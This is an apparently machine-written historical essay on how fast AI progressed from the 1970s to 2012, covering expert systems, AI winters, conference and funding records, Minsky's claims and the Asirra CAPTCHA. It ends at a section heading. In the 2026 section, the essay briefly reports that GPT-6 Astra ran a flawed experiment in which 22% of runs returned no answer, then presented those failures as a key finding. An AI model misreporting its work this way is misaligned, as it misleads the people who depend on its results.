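# Was AI progress slow in the 1990s and 2000s? Researchers' judgements of the field's pace and how they look in hindsight

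## The field from 1970 to 2012 and what its pace can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people, such as understanding speech, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. Through the 1990s and 2000s, many AI researchers described their field as slow or stalled, and some thought its goal was centuries away. Others reported steady progress at the same time. Machines have since done much of what the pessimists doubted, but that alone doesn't prove the optimists right. "Progress is slow" can refer to test results, grant money or how far the field is from its goal, and the same person could be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

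### From hand-written rules to trained networks

In 1970 the leading laboratories built their programs out of symbols and explicit rules. A rule-based system stores statements of the form "if these facts hold, conclude this", and a program called an inference engine applies them one after another until it reaches an answer. People write every rule, so the system lacks whatever they leave out.

Terry Winograd's 1971 program SHRDLU, which answered typed English questions about blocks on a simulated table, was the showpiece of the period. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that the famous dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably, even in its simulated world of blocks. Researchers of the 1970s concluded that clever reasoning was of little use without a great deal of knowledge, and they began writing that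 knowledge down.

The result was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built one of the best known, Mycin, to diagnose blood infections. The group then removed the medical rules and kept the reasoning part as a shell, Emycin, which others could fill with rules from another field. This was slow because a "knowledge engineer" had to interview the specialist, draft rules, run them on test cases, trace each mistake back through the chain of rules behind it, and return to the specialist to ask what should change.

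Companies liked the idea. The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON, which started with 480 rules, to turn customers' orders into working machine configurations, and claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the late 1980s. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, had the impression that the hype of the early 1980s was about commercially useful programs for particular jobs, and that few people were promising a machine with the full range of human abilities.

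Then the market collapsed. Firms that had bought software to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire new experts to look after it: by 1989, as Communications of the ACM reports, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. An AI winter followed, meaning a period in which money for, and interest in, work labelled artificial intelligence falls sharply. (Historians disagree on whether it was the first or the second.)

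Meanwhile, IBM had been developing a different approach, which was less visible because IBM did not call it AI. A statistical model contains numbers, called parameters, that a computer estimates from data. To transcribe speech, for instance, the computer can count how often each word follows each other word in a large body of text, then use those frequencies to choose between words that sound alike, without being given rules of grammar. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, Fred Jelinek's group got much of its text from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the group's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence.

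By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had a similar effect on the study of reasoning under uncertainty. By the end of the 1990s, an ordinary home computer could transcribe dictation well enough to be useful. *2006* (2007), a survey of the field's history and outlook, found that probabilistic methods, neural networks and other alternatives were by then getting more attention than older rule-based methods.

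A neural network is a model made of layers of adjustable weights. The layers take in numbers representing the input, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, and multiply and add them to produce an answer. Training repeatedly compares the network's answers on many examples with the correct ones, each time adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This suits skills that people have but cannot spell out. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* explains that what we know intuitively can't be reduced to a clear sequence of steps, but a machine can often learn it from practice.

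Neural networks date from the field's earliest days. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with a single layer of weights could recognise, and the main textbooks of the following years left the subject out. Adding layers removed that limit, but researchers then needed a way to adjust the weights in the middle layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a solution, backpropagation, which works the error backwards from the output through each layer. Ten years later, commercial machines were reading handwritten digits on cheques with a neural network from Bell Labs. Even so, neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, when there was enough computing power and data to train them well.

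The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It won by a wide margin over rivals that included programs specialists had refined for years. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has dominated the field since.

### Four things that "pace" can mean

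The simplest meaning of progress is improvement in scores on tasks. A benchmark fixes the task and the scoring method, so anyone can compare a system from 1990 with one from 2010. Scores are the easiest evidence to check, but they leave out the resources used to achieve them. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argued for weighing performance against the data, computing, expert knowledge and human supervision it requires. On their account, a system that matches an old score with fewer resources is also an advance. IBM's speech recogniser went from processing one sentence a night on a mainframe to live dictation on a home computer, which would count as huge progress even if its accuracy had not changed. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, adds that a result is less impressive the more hand-tuning it required.

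Pace can also mean progress towards human-level AI, that is, AI that can do the intellectual tasks people do about as well as people. This is hard to judge because nobody knows how much progress is still needed. Brundage notes that some researchers who answered surveys on the subject objected to the concept of human-level AI, since machines already far exceed people at some things while failing at others. He also records a common claim of the time, that AI's subfields had advanced rapidly while work on generally intelligent systems had not. A researcher could therefore report better translation every year and still feel no nearer to human-level AI.

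A third sense covers inputs: compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system), data, and people. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, show how far inputs and results can drift apart. In their figures computing resources double roughly every two years, while the output of AI papers and patents doubles every ten. Machine-learning benchmarks fall in between, at about two and a half to three years. They connect these rates with a formula that economists use for factories,

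$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}\,L^{0.8}$$

where $Y$ is research output, $K$ is computing capital, $L$ is the number of people employed in relevant occupations and $A$ stands for everything else. The exponents come from the way research organisations divide their income, with about 80% going on pay. Doubling $K$ multiplies output by $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, so it takes five doublings of computing, some ten years' worth, to double output by that route alone. The formula fits papers and patents better than it fits benchmarks, which have risen faster, and the authors suspect that AI's share of the world's computing has grown in recent years. Someone watching the hardware and someone counting papers would have given honest and very different accounts of the same decade.

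Finally, pace can mean how much attention and money the field gets. People usually mean this when they talk of AI winters. Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that busts cut research funding as well as commercial investment, and change which topics people work on. But attention and money are a poor measure of the other three kinds of pace. Douglas and Verstyuk report that the supposed winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, do not stand out in their data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they use only one data point per decade before 2000 and could miss a six-year slump.

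A dispute over neural networks shows what happens when people confuse these meanings. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks, the kind best suited to images, until the 2012 contest. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* calls this misleading and points to a 2011 contest in recognising traffic signs, where such networks did twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest competing program. Both accounts are probably true, since the critique is about how well the networks scored and the original sentence was about how little attention mainstream researchers gave them.

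### Description, explanation and projection

A judgement of pace usually has up to three parts: a description of the past ("we have got little better"), an explanation ("because we lack the right theory") and a projection ("so this will take a century"). Each part can be right or wrong on its own, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Testing the description requires measurements from before the date of the statement. Testing the explanation requires looking at what eventually removed the obstacle, or running an experiment that varies the supposed cause. Testing the projection requires waiting to see what happens.

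Suppose a translation researcher wrote in 1995 that machine translation had barely improved in ten years because of a shortage of hand-written knowledge about the world, and that a usable translator was therefore forty years away. Suppose also that the best program made 60 errors a page in 1985 and 50 in 1995, that "usable" meant 10 errors a page, and that a program trained on millions of translated sentences reached that level in 2015.

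| Part | The claim in 1995 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Little improvement since 1985 | Errors fell from 60 to 50 a page | Right |
| Explanation | Too little hand-written knowledge | Success came without anyone writing it | Wrong |
| Projection | Usable in 2035 | Usable in 2015 | Wrong by 20 years |

The researcher measured past progress correctly, but reached the date of 2035 by dividing the 40 remaining errors by 10 per decade. This is linear extrapolation, which assumes that each coming decade will add as much as each past one, and nothing in the description justifies that assumption.

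A correct forecast also doesn't make the description of progress that came with it correct. A colleague who said in 1995 that translation was advancing rapidly and would be usable by 2015 would have been right about the date by luck, but still wrong about the pace in 1995.

Scoring a judgement also requires settling which of the four meanings of "pace" the speaker had in mind. It would be unfair to mark a complaint about vanishing grants as wrong because error rates were falling.

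### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once it is known. It can affect anyone judging the 1990s from the 2020s. A reader who knows that deep learning succeeded can easily see its early supporters as far-sighted and everyone else as obtuse, and may also see the expert-system boom as an obvious bubble because the market later crashed.

Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave neural networks two sentences, saying that of the attempts to build learning programs from random networks, "none of them have met with any degree of success". That was a harsh but not foolish description of results up to 1983, three years before the paper that publicised backpropagation and twenty-nine before AlexNet. It reads like a blunder now because we know what came later. The judgement that aged badly was Rich's decision to drop the subject, which was a bet that it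 had little future.

Muehlhauser tried to correct for the bias by asking how he would have reacted to each period's claims at the time. He guessed that he would have found Hubert Dreyfus, the most substantial early critic of AI, persuasive, but said he could not be confident of this. His caution seems right for this kind of exercise. Written forecasts are better evidence because they cannot change after the event.

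A recent case shows the value of forecasts recorded in advance, because in a few years it may well seem that everyone saw it coming. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checking programs, and it passed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports the earlier forecasts. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that another problem on the Millennium list, which includes this one, would be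 solved by the end of the year.

### The yardstick of December 2026

Old projections can be judged against what AI systems do now. Besides proving theorems, these systems carry out long stretches of ordinary computer work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data, and installs and tests software. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Latent Space reports that it also reached 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics.

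They do less well when the job is open-ended. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports an earlier round, found that the best models satisfied 65% of the items on the checklists used for human work, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece. In the same round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first try.

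People disagree about whether all this amounts to human-level AI. Latent Space reports that a senior figure at OpenAI says artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym, is here. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, answers "almost", even when the definition is limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He had asked Anthropic's newest model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model failed to detect that flaw.

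Only some of the old projections can be scored so far. Anyone who expected human-level AI by 2000 was wrong, and anyone who said it would not come before 2010 was right, whatever one thinks of the newest models. A 1995 projection that it was centuries away now looks much less plausible than it did in 2010, but it can't be scored until people agree that human-level AI has arrived.

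## Funding, conference and teaching records: what slowed in the AI winters

The usual history of AI includes two winters, which *AI winter*, an online summary, dates to 1974–80 and 1987–93. In this account, researchers promised too much, sponsors lost patience and cut funding, and interest returned only years later.

Most accounts of the first AI winter start with the Lighthill report, a review of AI by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill that Britain's Science Research Council published in 1973. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and research into how the brain works, but opposed funding ambitious projects to combine the two into a new science of machine intelligence. The British government then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. American funding was tightening too. ARPA, the Pentagon's research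 agency, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford and without formal competition. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work with no direct military purpose, and it became DARPA, adding "Defense" to its name, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM.

The second winter followed the expert-system boom. Several companies sold empty shells like Emycin for customers to fill with their own rules. Senator explains that these made a poor business because most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge, and customers wanted software that already contained it. Other firms, such as Symbolics, sold Lisp machines, special workstations that ran Lisp, the language most AI researchers used, at high speed. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo,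 which had far more customers, soon overtook Lisp machines. That market collapsed because ordinary computers improved, so its collapse doesn't show whether AI programs worked.

### Growth in the 1970s

Haigh accepts that the cuts of the 1970s happened but denies that they amounted to a winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst, it had 3,500. Membership grew by about 23% a year after the report, up from roughly 19% a year before it. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing can't explain most of SIGART's increase. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily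 more common in print through the 1970s. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which the usual history treats as a golden age.

Haigh also doubts that the Lighthill report brought down funding in other countries, because it is unclear how an attack on one British laboratory could have done so. The Science Research Council ordered the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's controversial laboratory at Edinburgh. The American law arose separately, from Vietnam-era concern about military power over university research.

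The memory of a winter probably comes from the few laboratories that had depended on ARPA's large, informal contracts, because their staff and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading through universities that had never had such contracts.

SIGART's membership could have grown even while research budgets shrank, but Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher whose history Muehlhauser quotes, sides with Haigh. He wrote that the promise of useful applications kept up overall funding from government and industry, and he called 1975–85 "boomtimes". Confidence did fall, however. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered it as being in "explosive growth". By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on anything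 complicated.

### The warning of 1984

Researchers were already using the term "AI winter" during the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel that Drew McDermott of Yale chaired at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Start-ups were multiplying at the time, and anyone with a few months' experience of AI could find a well-paid job. McDermott asked the audience to imagine a worst case in which DARPA's new Strategic Computing programme collapsed within five years because its self-driving vehicles did not work. Japan would give up its rival project, every start-up would fail, nobody would be able to get money for AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their work. He did not think this or even a milder version likely.

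Roger Schank, also of Yale, described how it could happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people, so many of the staff had done little more than read a book on the subject. When these groups failed to deliver, the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and research funding would suffer. He also recalled that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, and that he had answered that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now thought even fifty might not be enough.

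Other speakers were calmer. John McDermott, who designed DEC's XCON, argued that disappointed customers would learn what the technology could do and keep paying for it. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the hardware and expert-system companies but thought government funding would probably grow. When someone in the audience reminded him that DARPA had cut speech research severely in the late 1970s, Ohlander replied that there was no chance of a repeat and that most of the AI programme had survived the earlier cut. His account of that cut supports Haigh's view of the decade, although it was second-hand.

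He was right about the shake-out but wrong about the funding. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leaders then moved computing money towards high-speed numerical work, as Communications of the ACM reports. Haigh slightly overstates the case in *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on AI as a brand, by stating that McDermott's whole scenario had come true by 1989. Of the best-known expert-system companies on Senator's list, Carnegie Group was bought by another firm in 1998 and Inference in 1999, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

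### What shrank after 1986

AI conferences had grown quickly with the boom. Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *AAAI-86*, put attendance at the first AAAI conference, in 1980, at about 800 researchers. Some 5,100 people came in 1986, and 110 exhibitors took up 80,000 square feet, according to Stone (1987), in *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. Haigh gives 1986 as the peak for AI conferences as a whole. The records disagree about what happened next:

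| Record | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attendance at AI conferences | Peak in 1986 | Lowest around 1999; full recovery in the early 2010s | Communications of the ACM |
| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English text | Peak in the 1980s | Under a third of the peak by 2010, and still falling | Communications of the ACM |
| Papers on working applications at AAAI's applications conference | 30 in 1989 | 18 in 1996 | Senator |
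| AI in ACM's model degree | One advanced elective in 1968 | A required subject for all students in 1991 | Communications of the ACM |

None of the records shows a winter ending in 1993. Attendance kept falling for about six more years, which is one reason Haigh describes a single slump of about two decades. But the fall in attendance exaggerates the loss to research. Schank complained in 1984 that the AAAI meeting was turning into a show for venture capitalists, so attendance would have dropped when the investors and salespeople stopped coming, even if every researcher had stayed. The number of applications is even weaker evidence, because it depends on how many papers the organisers chose to accept.

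Universities changed much less than the market did. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other fields in large numbers. In 1968 ACM's model degree described its AI course as "essentially descriptive", a survey of things that had worked. By 1991 the model degree included nine compulsory lecture hours on AI and robotics, as many as on databases, even as AI companies were failing. The slump mainly hurt people at the start of their careers, because grants became harder to get and there were fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs. Analytics India Magazine reports that the yearly number of AI papers rose more than ninefold from 1996 to the mid-2010s, and enrolment in Stanford's introductory AI course elevenfold. Much of that growth may have come after 2012, so it is weak evidence about the slump itself.

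The timing of prizes differs again from that of the other records. AI researchers won ACM's Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1975 and then not again until 1994. That gap covers the entire expert-system boom, so dating the winters by Turing Awards would wrongly place one in the mid-1980s. After 1994, the next sixteen awards went to researchers outside AI.

The slump may also have been largely British and American. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh warns that English-language histories have mostly ignored such places.

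### Two results from the slump

Judea Pearl published his book on Bayesian networks in 1988, two years after attendance peaked. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Beside each item is a small table showing how probable it is, given its direct causes (its "parents" in the diagram). Multiplying the entries together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

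$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i)\big)$$

Listing the probability of every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts takes more than a billion numbers, but a network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 if no fact has more than three direct causes.

Suppose that a car fails to start if the battery is flat or the tank is empty, and only then, and that each fault independently has a 10% chance. The chance that the car fails to start is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If it does fail, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flat battery:

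$$P(\text{flat}\mid\text{no start})=\frac{1\times 0.1}{0.19}\approx 0.53$$

If someone then finds the tank empty, that alone explains the failure, so the probability of a flat battery drops back to 10%. If they instead find the headlights dim, which is nine times as likely with a flat battery as with a good one, the probability rises to 91%. The network computes the probabilities of causes from their effects and updates them with each new observation.

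Expert systems handled uncertainty badly. Some calculated a degree of confidence in their conclusions, but used rules that Haigh describes as arbitrary. Under a rule such as "if the car won't start, suspect the battery", the battery remains a suspect even when the tank turns out to be empty, unless somebody thinks of that case and writes another rule. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that became standard after 1995, recalled that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted the probabilistic approach within a few years. Pearl received the Turing Award for this work in 2011, when the slump was nearly over.

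The Bell Labs digit reader took longer to build. Work began in the mid-1980s with handwriting samples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. People write each digit in many ways. The resulting network was convolutional, meaning it slides the same small grid of weights across the whole image, so once it learns to detect a slanting stroke in one corner, it can detect that stroke anywhere. Later layers combine strokes into larger shapes, and the last layer gives each of the ten digits a score.

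Cheques are harder to read than single digits because handwritten figures run into each other and have to be split correctly. The designers, who included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, added a method they called graph transformer networks. The system tries several ways of splitting the amount, scores the resulting characters, and picks the reading with the best total. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct reading gets the best score. After successful field trials, the technology went into NCR's commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, about three years before conference attendance reached its lowest point.

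Two successes picked with hindsight can't show how fast the field moved over a decade, but they do show that research didn't stop. Progress could easily have looked slow to people in the field. In 1994 David Brée, who led the AI group at the University of Manchester, told Haigh, then a student there, that AI was mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three "islands of success", the most recent being neural networks.

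### Work under other names

Anyone who counted only work labelled "AI" in the 1990s would have missed much of what people now call AI. Companies were dropping the label even before the bust. At the 1984 panel, someone from a large company said that its group of four was already saying "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems" and trying to stop saying "AI". *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 trade-press article, observed that companies using the technology had found it wise to hide it. Programs that applied if-then rules remained in use as "business logic", and rule processing became a feature of ordinary databases such as Oracle's.

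Researchers also moved to neighbouring fields. From 1995, AAAI sponsored an annual conference on data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of records. The conference became independent in 1999, around the time attendance at AI conferences reached its lowest point. Speech recognition had counted as AI when ARPA funded it in the 1970s, but not at IBM. Neural-network specialists preferred terms such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", partly because "AI" had become an embarrassment and partly because believers in hand-written rules dominated AAAI. Communications of the ACM recounts that when Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine-learning researchers to join its programme committee, but few accepted.

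Whether attendance rose or fell after the 1980s depends on the conference. Stone's figures put attendance at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the two big general meetings of the 1980s, at about 5,100 in the middle of that decade, in the age of expert systems. By 2019 it had fallen to 3,015, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). But NeurIPS, the neural-network conference that began in 1987, expected 13,500 people in 2019. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* found that total attendance at the large AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, almost quadrupling.

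During the boom, the label had instead made the field look larger than it was. Schank complained that many members of corporate AI groups had only a slight connection with the field, yet a count of people working in AI would have included them all. In Haigh's view, whether work was called AI depended more on the people, institutions and sponsors involved than on its technical content. If he is right, counts of "AI" overstate how much research grew before 1986 and how much it shrank afterwards.

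### The expert-system bust and the present boom

Senator's comparison of the expert-system boom with the current boom in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, has the same problem with labels, because he counted papers by the terms in their titles. Eight papers at the first AAAI conference had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. The count for "large language model" or its abbreviation rose from one in 2022 to two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Investment rose from about $1 billion in 1985 to more than $252 billion in 2024. US prices roughly tripled over that period, so the real increase was about eightyfold.

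Senator sees familiar patterns in the excitement and in the need for special hardware. But the hardware business is very different this time. Manufacturers made Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories, while some of the richest companies in the world produce today's AI chips. He also cites an MIT project that found 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing, and a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one purpose. He was writing in 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, so these figures predate the models that now do long stretches of office work.

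Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, which happened to expert systems, expectations collapse and money disappears. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds people's hopes and transforms the world, as the internet did. He expects and hopes for realism but does not rule out explosion.

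Even a collapse in investment would not make existing models perform worse. Expert systems failed as a business, but rule processing survived inside other software because it was useful. Money and attention can also grow much faster than results. In 1984, with conference attendance climbing towards its peak, Robert Wilensky told Schank, his former teacher, that doomsday had already arrived because there was "no content in this conference". In 1997, with attendance close to its lowest, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. A student deciding whether to go into AI in either year had good reason to look at grants and job openings, but would have needed test results to find out whether the programs were improving.

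## What researchers said about progress at the time, 1990 to 2010

In May 2003 Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded MIT's AI laboratory in 1959, gave a speech attacking most current AI research. Wired quoted him calling the field "brain dead". According to Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005), he meant the previous thirty years of work, especially efforts to build autonomous robots. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, answered that the last fifteen years had been very exciting. Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003) reported that the researchers Minsky criticized said they were a bit insulted, but that nobody seemed surprised.

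Minsky and Russell sound as if they disagreed about the facts. For the most part they were measuring different things.

### Common sense against working methods

Minsky felt that the reporter had left out the important parts, so on May 14 he posted his own, much milder version than "brain dead" in rick++'s online discussion *"father" of A.I. bashes kids* (2003). He granted that AI had produced programs that recognise spoken words, printed characters and faces, and that expert systems had become widely productive. But he complained that every new kind of problem needed an almost entirely new program, because no program had common sense, the everyday knowledge that people share and rarely state. Only one major researcher, Douglas Lenat, had worked intensively on giving it to a computer. Lenat's system, Cyc, contained a great many facts that people had entered by hand, but Minsky thought it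 still could not compete with a child of two or three.

Russell judged progress by methods and the systems they made possible. The fifteen years before 2003 began with Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning. Communications of the ACM reports that Russell has compared Pearl's networks to George Boole's work on logic, because they gave researchers a notation and a way of calculating that they had lacked. By Russell's standard the period was a good one, and it also included dictation on home computers and machines that read cheques.

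Both descriptions are accurate by their own standards. Minsky was right when he told Discover in January 2007 that no machine could answer questions about the simple stories in a first-grade reading book. But calling the whole field "brain dead" contradicts his own list of successes.

Mind Hacks raised the problem that people change their tests of intelligence once computers pass them. In the 1960s, people said computers would never beat them at chess because chess takes intelligence. When computers began winning regularly in the 1980s, people stopped counting chess as a sign of intelligence. This criticism applies only partly to Minsky, because he named the same test in 2003, 2007 and 2008, and a test that doesn't change is fair even if it is very hard to pass.

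Minsky's explanation for the lack of progress has held up much worse. He told Discover that AI had run "out of high-level thinkers". He said researchers were all pushing logic, genetic algorithms (which imitate evolution), statistics or neural networks, and that none of these was getting far because they were too simple. He guessed that 20,000 to 30,000 people were working on neural networks and 40,000 to 50,000 on statistical prediction. He knew of three or four who were studying how a mind picks the few relevant memories out of millions, which he considered the heart of human problem-solving. Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* records another version of this criticism, that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the wish to reduce the brain to simple formulae.

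The programs that now answer questions about children's stories are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, without anyone entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Minsky may have been partly right that a mind has to reflect on its own work, since newer models write out intermediate steps and go back over them. But they learned to do this through training, which he had expected to fail without a much more elaborate initial design.

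He also blamed funders, who wanted to know what a researcher would do in each month of a contract. This was a fair account of what happened to his own laboratory after ARPA's informal contracts ended, but not of the field as a whole.

Lenat agreed with Minsky about the obstacle. In a talk called *Computers versus Common Sense*, he said AI had been held up because computers lacked the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people fall back on. He believed this was finally changing, but the figures Minsky gave Discover suggest otherwise. Cyc had gathered a couple of million items since 1984, and Minsky thought a person might need 50 million. At Cyc's average rate of about 87,000 a year, the remaining 48 million would have taken another 550 years. This estimate is crude because it assumes a constant rate, and Cyc's items may not be the same size as the anecdotes Minsky had in mind. Still,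 it shows why human-level AI could look centuries away if it depended on hand-written common sense.

Despite his complaints, Minsky was hopeful about the future. He told Discover that with five good programmers, he thought he could build a machine that switched between many ways of thinking in three to five years. The projection depended on money he did not have, so we can't judge whether he was right. He thought progress had stopped because people were doing the wrong work, and that it could restart quickly.

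### Dogs, cats and the Asirra test

Minsky's most checkable claim comes from *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, a set of slides dated April 16, 2008. Minsky (2008) wrote that no program at the time could "distinguish a dog from a cat", "recognize objects in typical rooms", or answer questions that four-year-olds can.

*Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) described a security system that relied on computers being bad at telling cats from dogs. It was a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that a website sets to keep out automated programs. Visitors saw twelve photographs from an animal-adoption site and had to pick out the cats. People solved it 99.6% of the time in under thirty seconds. The designers expected computers to fail almost always, barring a major advance in machine vision.

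Because a program must get all twelve photographs right, small gains in accuracy matter a great deal. If it classifies each photograph correctly with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, it passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = a^{12}$$

A program that guesses has an accuracy of $a = 0.5$ and passes once in 4,096 tries on average. Computer-vision experts had said in an informal poll that even 60% accuracy would be hard to beat without a major advance. Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, later reported the poll, and the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face reproduces Kaggle's text.

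The experts had already turned out to be wrong when Minsky made his slides. Twenty-three days earlier, on March 24, 2008, a cryptography archive received *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008), which describes a program that told cats from dogs 82.7% of the time. Golle measured the colours and textures in each photograph and gave the numbers to support-vector machines, a standard statistical method that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. The program was trained on about 8,000 pictures and used no deep learning.

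Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, in *Cats and Dogs*, later reached 92.9%, again without deep learning, by building one detector for cats' faces and another for dogs'. Kaggle then turned the problem into a contest. In its invitation, it recalled Deep Blue's victory at chess and asked entrants whether they could tell Fido from Mittens, according to Lopez (2013) in *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs*. Pierre Sermanet, a former student of Yann LeCun, won with a neural network that was right 98.9% of the time, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014).

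| Program or guess | Accuracy per photograph | Chance of passing a 12-photograph test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1 in 4,096 |
| Level the polled experts thought hard to beat | 60% | 1 in 459 |
| Golle, March 2008 | 82.7% | 10% |
| Parkhi and colleagues, about 2012 | 92.9% | 42% |
| Sermanet's network, from KDnuggets, early 2014 | 98.9% | 88% (from the formula) |

Taken literally, Minsky's claim about dogs and cats was already wrong when he showed the slides. A generous reader could reply that a program that gets one photograph in six wrong cannot really tell a dog from a cat, and a four-year-old would certainly do better. His claim about objects in ordinary rooms holds up well, though. Parkhi and colleagues report that in a 2011 contest that required programs to find whole animals in everyday scenes, a leading detector scored 31.7 for cats and 22.1 for dogs, compared with 54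 for bicycles. These scores are average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding every object and penalises false alarms.

The example of telling cats from dogs did more damage to Minsky's explanation. He had grouped this vision problem with questions that need knowledge of the world, as though a lack of common sense held back both. Programs later told cats from dogs without any common sense, first by using colour and texture statistics and then, within six years, by using neural networks, which he had criticised in the same slides for not supporting "Reflective Thought".

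Nobody recorded how many experts were polled or exactly when they answered, and 60% may have been a sensible figure at the time. But they were specialists judging their own subject, and they were wrong about needing an advance, because Golle used existing tools.

### Brooks on specialised subproblems

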